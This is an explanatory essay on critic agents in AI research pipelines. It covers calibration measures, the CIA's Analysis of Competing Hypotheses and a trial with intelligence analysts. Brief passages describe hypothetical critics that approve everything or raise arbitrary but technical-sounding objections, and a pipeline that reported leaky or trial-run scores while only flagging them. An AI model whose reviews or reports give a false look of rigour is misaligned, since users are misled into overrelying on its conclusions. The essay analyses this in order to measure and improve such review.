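# Do disconfirming agents make AI research pipelines better calibrated or only more confident?

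## Disconfirming agents and how to measure what they do

A disconfirming agent, or critic, is an AI agent instructed to find reasons why a conclusion from the AI research pipeline it belongs to is wrong. An AI research pipeline is software that takes a question or a dataset and carries out some or all of the steps of a study, using large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to do work that a researcher would otherwise do. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the set of prompts, tools and control logic that lets the model search the web, run code and choose its next step. The proposer is the agent that produces the hypothesis, result or conclusion under review.

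These systems vary widely in how much of a study they cover. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a more complete pipeline that drafts the task, generates ideas, plans, runs experiments in an isolated computing environment, gathers the results, builds baselines, analyses the results and writes the report, with a rubric check at every stage.

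### Where the critic sits

According to *Agon* (2026), most AI research systems follow a template set by the AI Scientist, a 2024 pipeline: generate ideas, write code, run experiments, draft the manuscript, then pass the draft to a reviewer agent. By then, a mistake in the idea or the code has already affected the later steps, so other designs introduce criticism earlier. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the critic comes in before any experiment. The research agent sends its five best candidate questions to a second model, without its scores or ranking, and gets one critique back. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) notes that Google's AI co-scientist, which generates hypotheses, explicitly tries to disprove them in its reflection stage. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) uses one panel of debating agents for hypotheses and another for the analysis of results.

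The clearest example of a disconfirming agent is the "Falsifier" in *FALCA* (2026), a system for deep search, the task of answering a hard question through a long chain of web searches. The Falsifier is instructed to attack one candidate answer from the main agent, looking for refuting evidence before supporting evidence. It must open authoritative pages before rejecting anything, rather than rely on search snippets, and it must distinguish a hard contradiction from missing evidence. It may return "survive" only if it finds direct support for the candidate on the key points of the question, even if it has found no contradiction.

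Critics also differ in whether their objections are binding. The critic in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* only gives advice, and the research agent decides which points to adopt. In other systems, an objection blocks the work until someone fixes the problem. Ding and colleagues observe that a reviewer agent or debating peer usually comes from the same model family as the agent whose work it reviews. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) adds that an agent reviewing its own output often accepts the flawed premises it started from, and that debate systems typically run every debater on one base model. A critic that shares the proposer's model may find the same mistakes plausible.

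### AlphaLab's builder, critic and tester

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the bank Morgan Stanley that takes a dataset and a plainly worded objective, explores the data, writes its own evaluation code and then runs up to 50 experiments. This code scores every experiment. If it is wrong, each later experiment optimizes for the wrong score, and the "playbook", the pipeline's running notes on what works, accumulates false lessons. AlphaLab therefore applies its critic to the evaluation code.

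The loop starts with a builder agent, which writes the code that loads the data, splits it into training and test sets, and computes the scores. A critic then audits the code for data leakage (test answers getting into the training data), lookahead bias (using information that would not yet have existed at the time of prediction) and errors in the metric. The critic is a fresh agent that shares no context with the builder, so it sees the code but not the reasoning that made the code seem right. If it finds a critical issue, the code goes back to the builder. Otherwise, a tester agent writes and runs an automated test suite, and the loop ends when all the tests pass.

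The builder and critic are only partly separate. They run on the same model, and AlphaLab gives every agent in the campaign the same file of domain knowledge, which another agent wrote earlier. An error in that file would reach both the builder and the critic.

On a task to forecast road traffic from 862 freeway sensors, the critic found two faults in the first draft. In an edge case, the input window could extend into the period the model was supposed to predict, and one error measure assumed a weekly cycle of 168 hours where the standard benchmark uses 24. The critic returned "NEEDS FIXES" with line references. The builder fixed both faults, the critic approved the second version, and all 23 of the tester's tests passed on the first attempt. The exchange took about 40 minutes. On a currency-forecasting task, the critic caught a subtler fault in a volatility feature, which used the current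 day's closing price even though that price wouldn't be available at prediction time. On a third task, writing fast programs for graphics chips, it found that the correctness check used the new program's output as its own reference, so almost anything would have passed.

These are good catches, and a human reviewer could easily have missed the closing-price bug. But the loop also has a maximum number of rounds, because a language model told to find issues will, Hogan and colleagues write, "continue to find something to flag". In their experience, the substantive problems are gone within five to ten rounds, and what remains is stylistic or inconsequential. An objection from any critic of this kind is therefore weak evidence of a fault, because the critic would probably have objected even if there were none.

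Some faulty results also got through. When the team reviewed the campaigns by hand, it found implausibly low forecasting errors on an electricity dataset, probably from data leakage. AlphaLab had flagged these scores in its periodic reports but had not removed them. In the traffic campaign, some leaderboard scores came from trial runs on 10 test instances instead of the 6,034 in the full evaluation.

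The critic's contribution is unknown because Hogan and colleagues never ran the system without it. They did remove other components to measure their effects, and the best result on one task was 12.5% worse without the exploration phase and 2.5% worse without the playbook. They cite the demands of a full campaign, which takes roughly 40 hours and $150 to $200 in model fees. But building the evaluation code uses only about 1% of a campaign's tokens, so they could have built it several times with and without the critic at little cost and counted the surviving bugs. Without that comparison, the tester alone might have caught some of the same faults. The critic also returns a verdict without a probability, so there is no way to tell whether its review made anyone's confidence more accurate.

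### Four things a critic might change

That last gap matters because "the critic helped" can mean several things. The pipeline's conclusions might be true more often, its stated confidence might better match how often they are true, or it might get better at telling its sound conclusions from its unsound ones. The output might also only look more careful because the report mentions that a review took place. A critic can have any one of these effects without the others, and each has its own measure.

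**Accuracy** is the share of conclusions that are true. A critic raises it only if the pipeline acts on the objections, by repairing the code or dropping the conclusion. If the pipeline or its reader accepts only some conclusions, the related measure is the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted conclusions that are false.

**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, that among predictions with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. In the paper's example, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

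**Overconfidence** is the simplest summary of a calibration failure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success. They define overconfidence as the mean estimate minus the actual success rate.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is finer-grained. One sorts the estimates into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, and averages the gaps:

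ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy − mean confidence |

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of conclusions in a group, and N is the number overall. A perfect score is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a predictor can push ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. ECE also depends on the boundaries between groups, and researchers rarely justify their choice of boundaries in their papers.

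**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome *y* is 1 for a true conclusion and 0 for a false one:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the real ones. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on what share of the conclusions is true, so a critic can change it only by changing the conclusions.

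**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to true conclusions than to false ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true conclusion has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so adding ten points to all of them doesn't change it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) concludes that a confidence signal can be well calibrated yet undiscriminating, or the reverse.

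All of the calibration and discrimination measures require a confidence level for each conclusion and a verdict on whether it was true. Both are hard to get in research. A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it assigns internally to its words, the number it states when asked, or the hedging in its prose, and these can differ. Readers of a pipeline's report have only the text. Novel scientific conclusions also have no answer key. Kaddour and colleagues used coding tasks because tests either pass or fail, and they acknowledge that scientific workflows often lack any such ground truth. Much of what can be measured about critics therefore comes from tasks whose answers are easier to check than research conclusions.

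### Three critics compared

Suppose a proposer reaches 100 conclusions and gives each a probability of 80%, but 30 are true. All the estimates fall in one group, with accuracy 0.30 and mean confidence 0.80, so ECE is 0.50. AUROC is also 0.50, because every true conclusion ties with every false one.

Critic A raises general doubts about every conclusion, such as small samples and untested assumptions, and the pipeline lowers every estimate to 50%. Critic B finds a serious flaw in 40 of the 70 false conclusions, and the pipeline lowers its estimates for those 40 to 10% and leaves the rest unchanged. Critic C finds no flaws, and the proposer raises all its estimates to 90% because its conclusions passed a review. The last column of the table applies to a reader who has time to check 60 of the conclusions by hand and starts with the most probable.

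| | Estimates after review | ECE | Brier | AUROC | True conclusions among the 60 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% for all | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 18 on average |
| Critic A | 50% for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18 on average |
| Critic B | 10% for 40 false ones, 80% for the other 60 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 30 |
| Critic C | 90% for all | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 18 on average |

After Critic B's review, the 40 conclusions at 10% are all false, so the gap between estimate and accuracy is 0.10. The 60 at 80% include all 30 true ones, so their accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.30. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. For AUROC, there are 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one true and one false conclusion. The true one now has the higher estimate in 1,200 pairs, and the other 900 are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 450)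 / 2,100, or about 0.79.

Critics A and B have nearly the same ECE, with A's slightly better. A study that reported only calibration would therefore rank A first, even though A doesn't help a reader choose which conclusions to check. A reader who can check 60 conclusions would have to pick them arbitrarily, and on average 18 of them would be true. With Critic B, the same reader could skip 40 conclusions without missing any true ones.

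The Brier score puts Critic B only narrowly ahead, and its components explain why. The uncertainty term is 0.21 for every row of the table. Critic A cuts the calibration term from 0.25 to 0.04 but has zero resolution. Critic B leaves a calibration term of about 0.06 but gains 0.06 in resolution. A reader can correct calibration alone but cannot supply the missing resolution. Anyone who knew from experience that this pipeline is right 30% of the time could subtract 50 points from every original estimate and bring ECE to zero without reading a single conclusion. A similar correction after Critic B's review (treating 80% as 50% and 10% as zero) would also bring ECE to zero while preserving the ranking of the conclusions.

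Critic A produces a *uniform shift*, which raises or lowers all estimates equally and so adds no information about which are right. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish this from a differential shift, which lowers confidence more on failures than on successes. They tell the two apart by comparing the average change on true conclusions with the average change on false ones. Critic A lowers confidence by an average of 30 points on both, while Critic B lowers it by an average of 40 points on false conclusions and leaves it unchanged on true ones.

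A uniform shift can still be useful if a pipeline is badly overconfident and people act on its numbers, but whether it helps depends on how well calibrated the pipeline was before the shift. If 80 of the 100 conclusions had been true, the proposer's 80% confidence would have been correct, and the same 30-point cut would have raised ECE from zero to 0.30.

A critic that always finds a specific objection, the kind AlphaLab's cap exists to contain, is harder to spot than one that raises general doubts. It might pick 40 of the 100 conclusions without regard to their truth, write a detailed objection to each, and lower the confidence in each to 10%. On average, 12 of those 40 would be true. ECE would still fall from 0.50 to 0.38, while AUROC would stay at 0.50. The log would be full of specific, technical-sounding criticisms and would look much more like Critic B's than Critic A's.

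Critic C improves only the appearance of care. It passes every conclusion, so its approval is no evidence that a conclusion is true. A clean review from Critic B does justify some added confidence, because half of the 60 conclusions that pass it are true, against 30% before the review. Yet a report would describe both reviews the same way, as an independent agent looking for problems and finding none. Ding and colleagues make a similar complaint about agents that debate until they agree, saying that without an outside check the consensus "adds confidence without adding evidence". The danger for the person who uses the pipeline's results is overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

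None of the three critics has changed accuracy so far, because nobody has acted on the reviews. If the pipeline discards every conclusion below 50%, Critic B lowers the false discovery rate from 70% to 50%. The pipeline keeps all 100 conclusions under Critics A and C, so the rate stays at 70%.

### Why intelligence analysis is a fair comparison

Direct evidence on critics in AI pipelines is recent and limited. People have organised disagreement among themselves for much longer, and intelligence services are perhaps the closest match to an AI research pipeline. Analysts work from uncertain evidence, some of it planted, that usually fits several explanations. Their conclusions go to a minister or commander who cannot redo the analysis and has to decide how far to trust it.

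Readers of an AI pipeline's report often lack the information they need to reproduce the run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the necessary random seeds or execution traces.

Intelligence services responded to the problem with formal methods. The two best known are the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores rival explanations in a matrix and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, and devil's advocacy, which assigns someone to argue against a view whatever that person believes. Researchers have tested both in controlled experiments. The comparison with AI pipelines is limited, since two human analysts differ in training and memory in a way that two copies of one model do not. But a critic agent's instructions are similar in that they assign it to look for errors whether or not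 it would otherwise accept the conclusion.

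## How the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses ranks explanations

Richards Heuer developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA. *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a CIA memorial article by the former agency analyst James Bruce, traces the method to a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who had defected to the United States. Some CIA officers believed that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive them, and others believed he was genuine. Heuer found the case against Nosenko persuasive, then changed his mind when he read the case for him. He concluded that both sides had argued like lawyers, choosing the evidence that suited them, and he wanted a procedure that would make this harder.

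Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he says analysts usually pick the answer they think is most likely, compare the available information with it, and stop if the two fit. But most of this information may fit the other answers equally well.

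*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) links the spread of structured techniques such as ACH to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which prompted reviews of intelligence failures. A 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory, and the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* and a UK Ministry of Defence handbook both include ACH. The CIA manual describes ACH as "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cites no evidence. When the research institute RAND reviewed structured techniques, it found that US agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis.

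### The eight steps

Heuer's procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts who see the problem differently. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support, and drop only those that the evidence contradicts.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Assumptions belong on the list, and so does the absence of something that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true.
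3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Take one row at a time and mark the item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies ranks first.
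6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

In the third step, which departs furthest from ordinary habit, the analyst works across a row and asks whether the item is *diagnostic*, meaning that it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. Heuer uses the example of a high temperature, which helps a doctor establish that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. He also gives a made-up matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements have no diagnostic value because he might say one thing and do another, so they fit every hypothesis. More frequent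 radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

A critic in an AI pipeline usually skips this test. It looks for objections to the one conclusion it is given, without checking whether they also apply to the alternatives. A small sample, for instance, weakens every explanation that rests on it, so it should lower confidence in all of them without favoring any.

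### Why only the inconsistencies count

Heuer argued that the fifth step should ignore supporting evidence because an analyst can always compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis, and the same facts may fit its rivals. Evidence that clearly contradicts a reasonable hypothesis is harder to find and more informative. He also thought that people naturally give supporting evidence too much weight, and that ignoring it would correct for this.

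In the version that analysts now learn, according to Mandel and colleagues, the analyst rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but adds up only the negative ratings. In their example with five items of evidence, Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and Hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher, with a total of −1 against A's −2, although almost nothing supports B and four of the five items strongly support A.

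### The four-tribe task

A problem with a known answer makes it easier to judge whether this matters. Mandel and colleagues designed one for their experiment with British intelligence analysts. A person from the fictional region of Zuma belongs to one of four tribes: the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) or Dengo (45%). The analyst knows what share of each tribe has each of 12 attributes, and which of these attributes the person has.

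Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each tribe. For every tribe, one multiplies its base rate (its share of the population) by the likelihood of each observed cue, which is the share of the tribe that matches the person on that cue. One then divides each result by the total for all four tribes:

P(tribe | cues) = base rate × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₁₂ / (sum of the same product over all four tribes)

If the person lacks an attribute, the likelihood is one minus the published share. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion and the person does not, so the likelihood is .10. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the cues are independent within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues also made this assumption, and acknowledge that the task doesn't require it.

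ACH requires a rating for each cell but has no official rule for converting a likelihood into a rating. The illustrative rule used here scores an observed cue 0 if its likelihood is above .25, −1 if it is .25, and −2 if it is .10. The table shows these scores in brackets.

| What the analyst knows about the person | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) | .90 | .90 |
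| Uses social media | .75 | .50 | .25 (−1) | .50 |
| Speaks Zebin | .50 | .75 | .50 | .25 (−1) |
| Employed | .25 (−1) | .25 (−1) | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) |
| Does not practise a religion | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) | .90 | .90 |
| Not from a large family | .75 | .50 | .25 (−1) | .50 |
| Not educated to age 16 | .50 | .75 | .50 | .25 (−1) |
| Not of high social status | .25 (−1) | .25 (−1) | .10 (−2) | .10 (−2) |
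| Speaks Zimban | .75 | .25 (−1) | .75 | .25 (−1) |
| No political affiliation | .25 (−1) | .75 | .25 (−1) | .75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | .75 | .50 | .60 | .40 |
| Not fair-skinned | .75 | .50 | .60 | .40 |
| Product of the 12 likelihoods, in millionths | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Base rate | .05 | .20 | .30 | .45 |
| Base rate × product, in millionths | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| **Bayesian probability** | **.08** | **.15** | **.46** | **.31** |
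| **ACH score** | **−7** | **−7** | **−7** | **−7** |

Each product is tiny because it multiplies 12 fractions, but only the products' relative sizes matter. With the base rates included, they add up to 5.56 millionths, and Conda's 2.56 millionths is 46% of the total. Conda is more than five times as probable as Acanda, even though their ACH scores are identical.

A different rule might break the tie but still rank the tribes in the wrong order. If a likelihood of .40 also counted −1, Dengo would fall to −9 and rank last, although it is the second most probable tribe. A simple count of inconsistent cells would not break the tie, because each tribe has five.

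Conda and Dengo have the same product over the first ten cues. Apart from the base rates, only the last two cues, clothing and skin colour, separate them, and together these favour Conda by .36 to .16. Neither row contains a minus, so neither affects the tally. An analyst following the fourth step might even delete both rows as consistent with every tribe.

### Faults in the method

Omitting base rates causes the most error here. If the four tribes were equally large, the Bayesian answer would be .36 for Acanda, .16 for Bango, .33 for Conda and .15 for Dengo, so Acanda would lead. Acanda's probability drops to .08 because the tribe is so small, but the ACH score doesn't account for tribe size. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) also objects that the method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. An analyst could enter the base rate as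 a row of evidence, since Heuer counts almost anything relevant as evidence, but none of the eight steps requires this.

Discarding support does little harm when a fact is likely under some hypotheses and unlikely under the rest, because the rest receive minuses and the tally captures the difference. The person's age, for example, has a probability of .90 for two tribes and .10 for the other two. The tally loses information when a fact is likely under one hypothesis and moderately likely under another, as with the clothing and skin colour. The National Research Council adds that a matrix with many unlikely hypotheses may produce a misleading tally for a favoured one. The unlikely hypotheses collect minuses easily, which makes the favoured one look strong by comparison.

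The rating is also ambiguous. Mandel and colleagues point out that ACH has no clear definition of "consistency", which could mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a sense that the two go together. These meanings can give opposite results. Of the four tribes, the Acanda and Bango have the highest employment rate, at 25%, so under the first definition, being employed is at least as consistent with being Acanda as with belonging to any other tribe. But only about 9% of the employed people in Zuma are Acanda, fewer than from any other tribe, so under the second, being employed is least consistent with being Acanda. Heuer suggested an optional refinement that would remove this ambiguity, which was to write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

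ACH also treats each row as a separate piece of evidence, even though rows may overlap. Two intelligence reports can come from one informant, and two results in a research pipeline can come from one faulty dataset. In the tribe task, employment and social status probably overlap. If an analyst deletes the status row to avoid counting the overlap twice, Conda and Dengo move to −5 and the other two to −6, so the ranking depends on what the analyst counts as one item. The simple Bayesian calculation has the same weakness, and deleting the row there raises Conda's probability from .46 to .54. A fuller Bayesian model could include the overlap, but ACH's column of minuses cannot represent it.

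Most fundamentally, Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's logic of disproof. Popper argued that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He was writing about universal laws, but intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, where one contrary fact rarely settles the matter. For example, Conda has two ratings of −2 even though it is the most probable tribe. Only 10% of its members have jobs, but this person may be among that 10%. A minus in the matrix also has no known error rate, whereas a rejection in a statistical test can have one.

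### The case for ACH as a record of reasoning

Defenders can reply that this arithmetic overlooks the method's purpose, and Heuer gives them support. He calls the count of minuses a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and he writes that "the matrix should not dictate the conclusion to you". On this view, the method is useful because the analyst considers more explanations, finds the few items on which the answer depends, and leaves a record that lets a colleague see exactly where they disagree. Analysts also rarely have a table of likelihoods like the one in the tribe task, and guessed likelihoods can make a poor judgment look precise.

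The best examples in defence of ACH involve a wider search. Bruce recalls an analyst, newly trained in ACH, who found that Libya had faked an accidental fire at its Rabta chemical weapons plant to make Western analysts believe that it had lost the plant. Heuer argues that ACH would also have helped before India's nuclear tests in 1998, which US intelligence failed to foresee. Analysts had reported no sign that a test was near, but they would also have seen none if India was hiding its preparations. Both cases were hand-picked, and the Indian one relies on hindsight. In both, the benefit comes from the first two steps of ACH, in which someone takes deception seriously as a hypothesis and asks what evidence it would leave, and has little to do with counting minuses.

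The defence is weaker against the criticism of the ranking, because Heuer claims that ACH does more than keep a good record. He writes that it "increases the odds of getting the right answer", and that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. These are claims about accuracy, but in Mandel and colleagues' experiment, analysts who used ACH were no more accurate than those who did not. Heuer also advises analysts who disagree with the matrix to add whatever factors are missing until it reflects their best judgment. This is sensible if the matrix only records their reasoning, but if it is supposed to check that reasoning, the advice lets them adjust it to fit what they already believed.

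Heuer also reports that people who use ACH tend to become less confident, because they give the alternatives more credit. He regards the drop in confidence as an honest reflection of uncertain evidence, and it may well improve an overconfident analyst's calibration. But the drop could equally be uniform across judgments, like Critic A's.

### ACH in AI agents

AI developers have begun to give the procedure to language models. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, built a benchmark of 988 cases from scientific papers, financial filings, IT failures and accident reports. They removed the conclusions from each document and asked models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. In one condition the model answered directly, and in the other it could choose from a library of 12 prompted skills, most taken from intelligence analysis, and run several in sequence. The ACH skill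 marks each item of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable and ranks the hypotheses by inconsistency, so that the one with the "least disconfirming evidence wins".

A second language model compared the resulting hypotheses in pairs, and Zhong and colleagues turned its verdicts into ratings. Nine of the 15 models improved with the skills. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60, on a scale where about 340 points separated the best from the worst. The type of case seems to have mattered. Averaged over the three scientific fields, ratings fell for 12 of the 15 models, but over finance, IT failures and accidents they rose for 11. One possible reason is that the scientific cases asked for a single hypothesis, so a model gained nothing from presenting a wide range of explanations.

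These figures cover the whole library, and the models chose which skills to use, so the figures don't isolate the effect of ACH. The judge rated qualities such as insight, breadth and use of evidence, and nobody checked whether the hypotheses were true. In the logs, some models developed several plausible explanations in their intermediate work but submitted only a few of them, a failure Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. Heuer's seventh step is meant to prevent this by requiring a report on all the hypotheses.

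An agent that follows the ACH skill to the letter will make the same errors as a human analyst, because the errors come from the arithmetic. It will leave out base rates, discard supporting evidence and count overlapping evidence twice. The three-way marking also removes the difference between weak and strong inconsistency. On the tribe task, the agent would produce the five-all tie if it marked the same cells as inconsistent. Heuer introduced the matrix partly because most people cannot keep three to seven hypotheses in mind while comparing each with every piece of evidence, but this reason is weaker for software. An agent that can run code could apply Bayes' theorem to the tribe task directly, although on a real research question it would have to estimate the likelihoods itself.

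The evidence that a better prompt can repair some of the omissions is modest so far, even though the repair looks easy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts on forecasting questions. An instruction to start with the base rate improved the Brier score slightly, by 0.016. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning produced worse forecasts than the control prompt, so naming the correct method evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it well.

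Other designs depart from ACH where it is weakest. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model fills in an ACH-style matrix and puts the most diagnostic rows first. The tool shows support as well as attacks, and the analyst can override any of the model's entries, which fits the defenders' idea of the matrix as a notebook. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses software faults in heavy vehicles. When a fault report already contains a theory, one agent must look for evidence for and against it, while the other agents never see it and so cannot anchor on it. But the final ranking gives weight to how many agents proposed each explanation, which brings back the problem of overlapping evidence if the agents share a model.

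Choosing the explanation with the least disconfirming evidence leaves open how to handle near ties. In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) works through a fictional cyberattack for which a language model proposes three explanations: ordinary cybercrime, which scores .832, a patient spying operation by a state (.812), and a state imitating criminals (.799). The framework selects a single explanation only if it leads by at least .10, so here it reports all three and lists the evidence that would distinguish them, such as signs that the attackers are keeping their access without trying to make money from it. It can compare only the explanations the model has proposed, and Pareschi leaves the risk of a missing one to future work.

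## What experiments with intelligence analysts found

The four-tribe task comes from a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, probably the most direct test of ACH on the people Heuer designed it for. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then did the task with instructions to follow all eight steps. The others took the course after the task and could use any method. Their instructions only asked them to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives.

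At the end, each analyst estimated the probability that the person belonged to each of the four tribes, and then the probability that the person was friendly or hostile (two tribes were friendly and two hostile). They also rated how useful each of the 12 facts had been. Mandel and colleagues analysed these answers. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written working. The table combines their results. Mean absolute error is the average difference between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the Bayesian one, so zero is perfect. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if ACH had no effect.

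| | ACH | No ACH | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | .26 | .21 | .14 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 | .13 |
| Correlation with the Bayesian ranking of the tribes | .29 | .24 | .78 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | .85 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 | < .001 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | .002 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | .68 | .17 | < .001 |

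Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make analysis worse. The ACH group did make larger errors on average, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from .02 in favour of ACH to .11 against it, and a trial with 25 people per group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about twice as large as this one. The results do make a large benefit unlikely, though one would hope for a large benefit from a technique that agencies teach as standard.

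Neither group did well. Random numbers would have produced an error of .33, so the analysts did use the information. But writing 25% for every tribe would have produced an error of .135, well below that of either group. Ignoring all 12 facts and giving each tribe's share of the population (the base rate) would have reduced the error to .095. Combining the 12 facts perfectly but leaving out the base rates, as ACH does, would have produced an error of .145. On this task, the base rates alone were more informative than all the other evidence, and only three of the ACH users took any account of them.

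The sums in the second row also show overconfidence. Exactly one of the four hypotheses is true, so the average probability should be 25%. The ACH group's average was 44% and the control group's was 39%, so they were overconfident by about 19 and 14 points, whichever tribe the person belongs to. Yet when the same analysts divided the possibilities into only friendly and hostile, their totals were .95 and .98. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately. ACH has analysts list many hypotheses but includes no step that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

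### Better judgments of evidence, but no better answers

The last row of the table shows the best result for ACH in any of these experiments. The benchmark for usefulness was probability gain, or how much knowing a fact improves one's chance of naming the right tribe. ACH users' ratings of usefulness followed this benchmark closely, while the control group's barely did. Heuer's row-by-row comparison should produce this result, and apparently it does after half a day of training.

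ACH did not improve accuracy, though. Mandel and colleagues found that analysts in the control group who rated the evidence better also made smaller errors (a correlation of −.42), while the correlation in the ACH group was only −.10. They suggest that ACH separates the weighing of evidence from the judging of hypotheses. A sample of 50 people may be too small to support that. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p of about .25, and nearly everyone in the ACH group rated the evidence well, so their ratings varied too little to show much correlation with error.

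The analysts' written working suggests a simpler explanation, that they had no good way to combine what they had learned. Only five of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires. Nineteen combined supporting and contradicting evidence, and one counted only supporting evidence. Only one analyst applied the scoring scale consistently across the facts, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their matrix.

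So the trial arguably did not test ACH as Heuer wrote it, but it did test the method as this organisation teaches it, with a short course and a sheet of instructions. Other users also depart from Heuer's version. Dhami and colleagues cite a study of US Army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also point out that the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence is under a hypothesis and add up those scores, which is close to the opposite of counting inconsistencies. Following Heuer's method strictly would not have helped much on this task either, because counting inconsistencies can easily produce a four-way tie, and most ACH users did end up with ties.

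The control group also differed less from the trained group than it might seem, because 14 of its 25 members drew a matrix unprompted, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The trial therefore mostly compared a matrix that people were taught with one they devised themselves.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible, which is called coherentization. If someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the correction takes five points off each. This cut the average error across both groups from .23 to .15, or by 35%. It also nearly eliminated the difference in error between the ACH users and the control group, since the ACH users' extra error had come mostly from totals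 that were too high.

This correction doesn't require looking at the evidence. It subtracts the same amount from each hypothesis's probability, except where the result would be negative, so it removes overconfidence without changing the ranking, much like the uniform shift produced by Critic A. The typical analyst, at .15, was still slightly further from the Bayesian answer than someone who gave each of the four hypotheses 25%.

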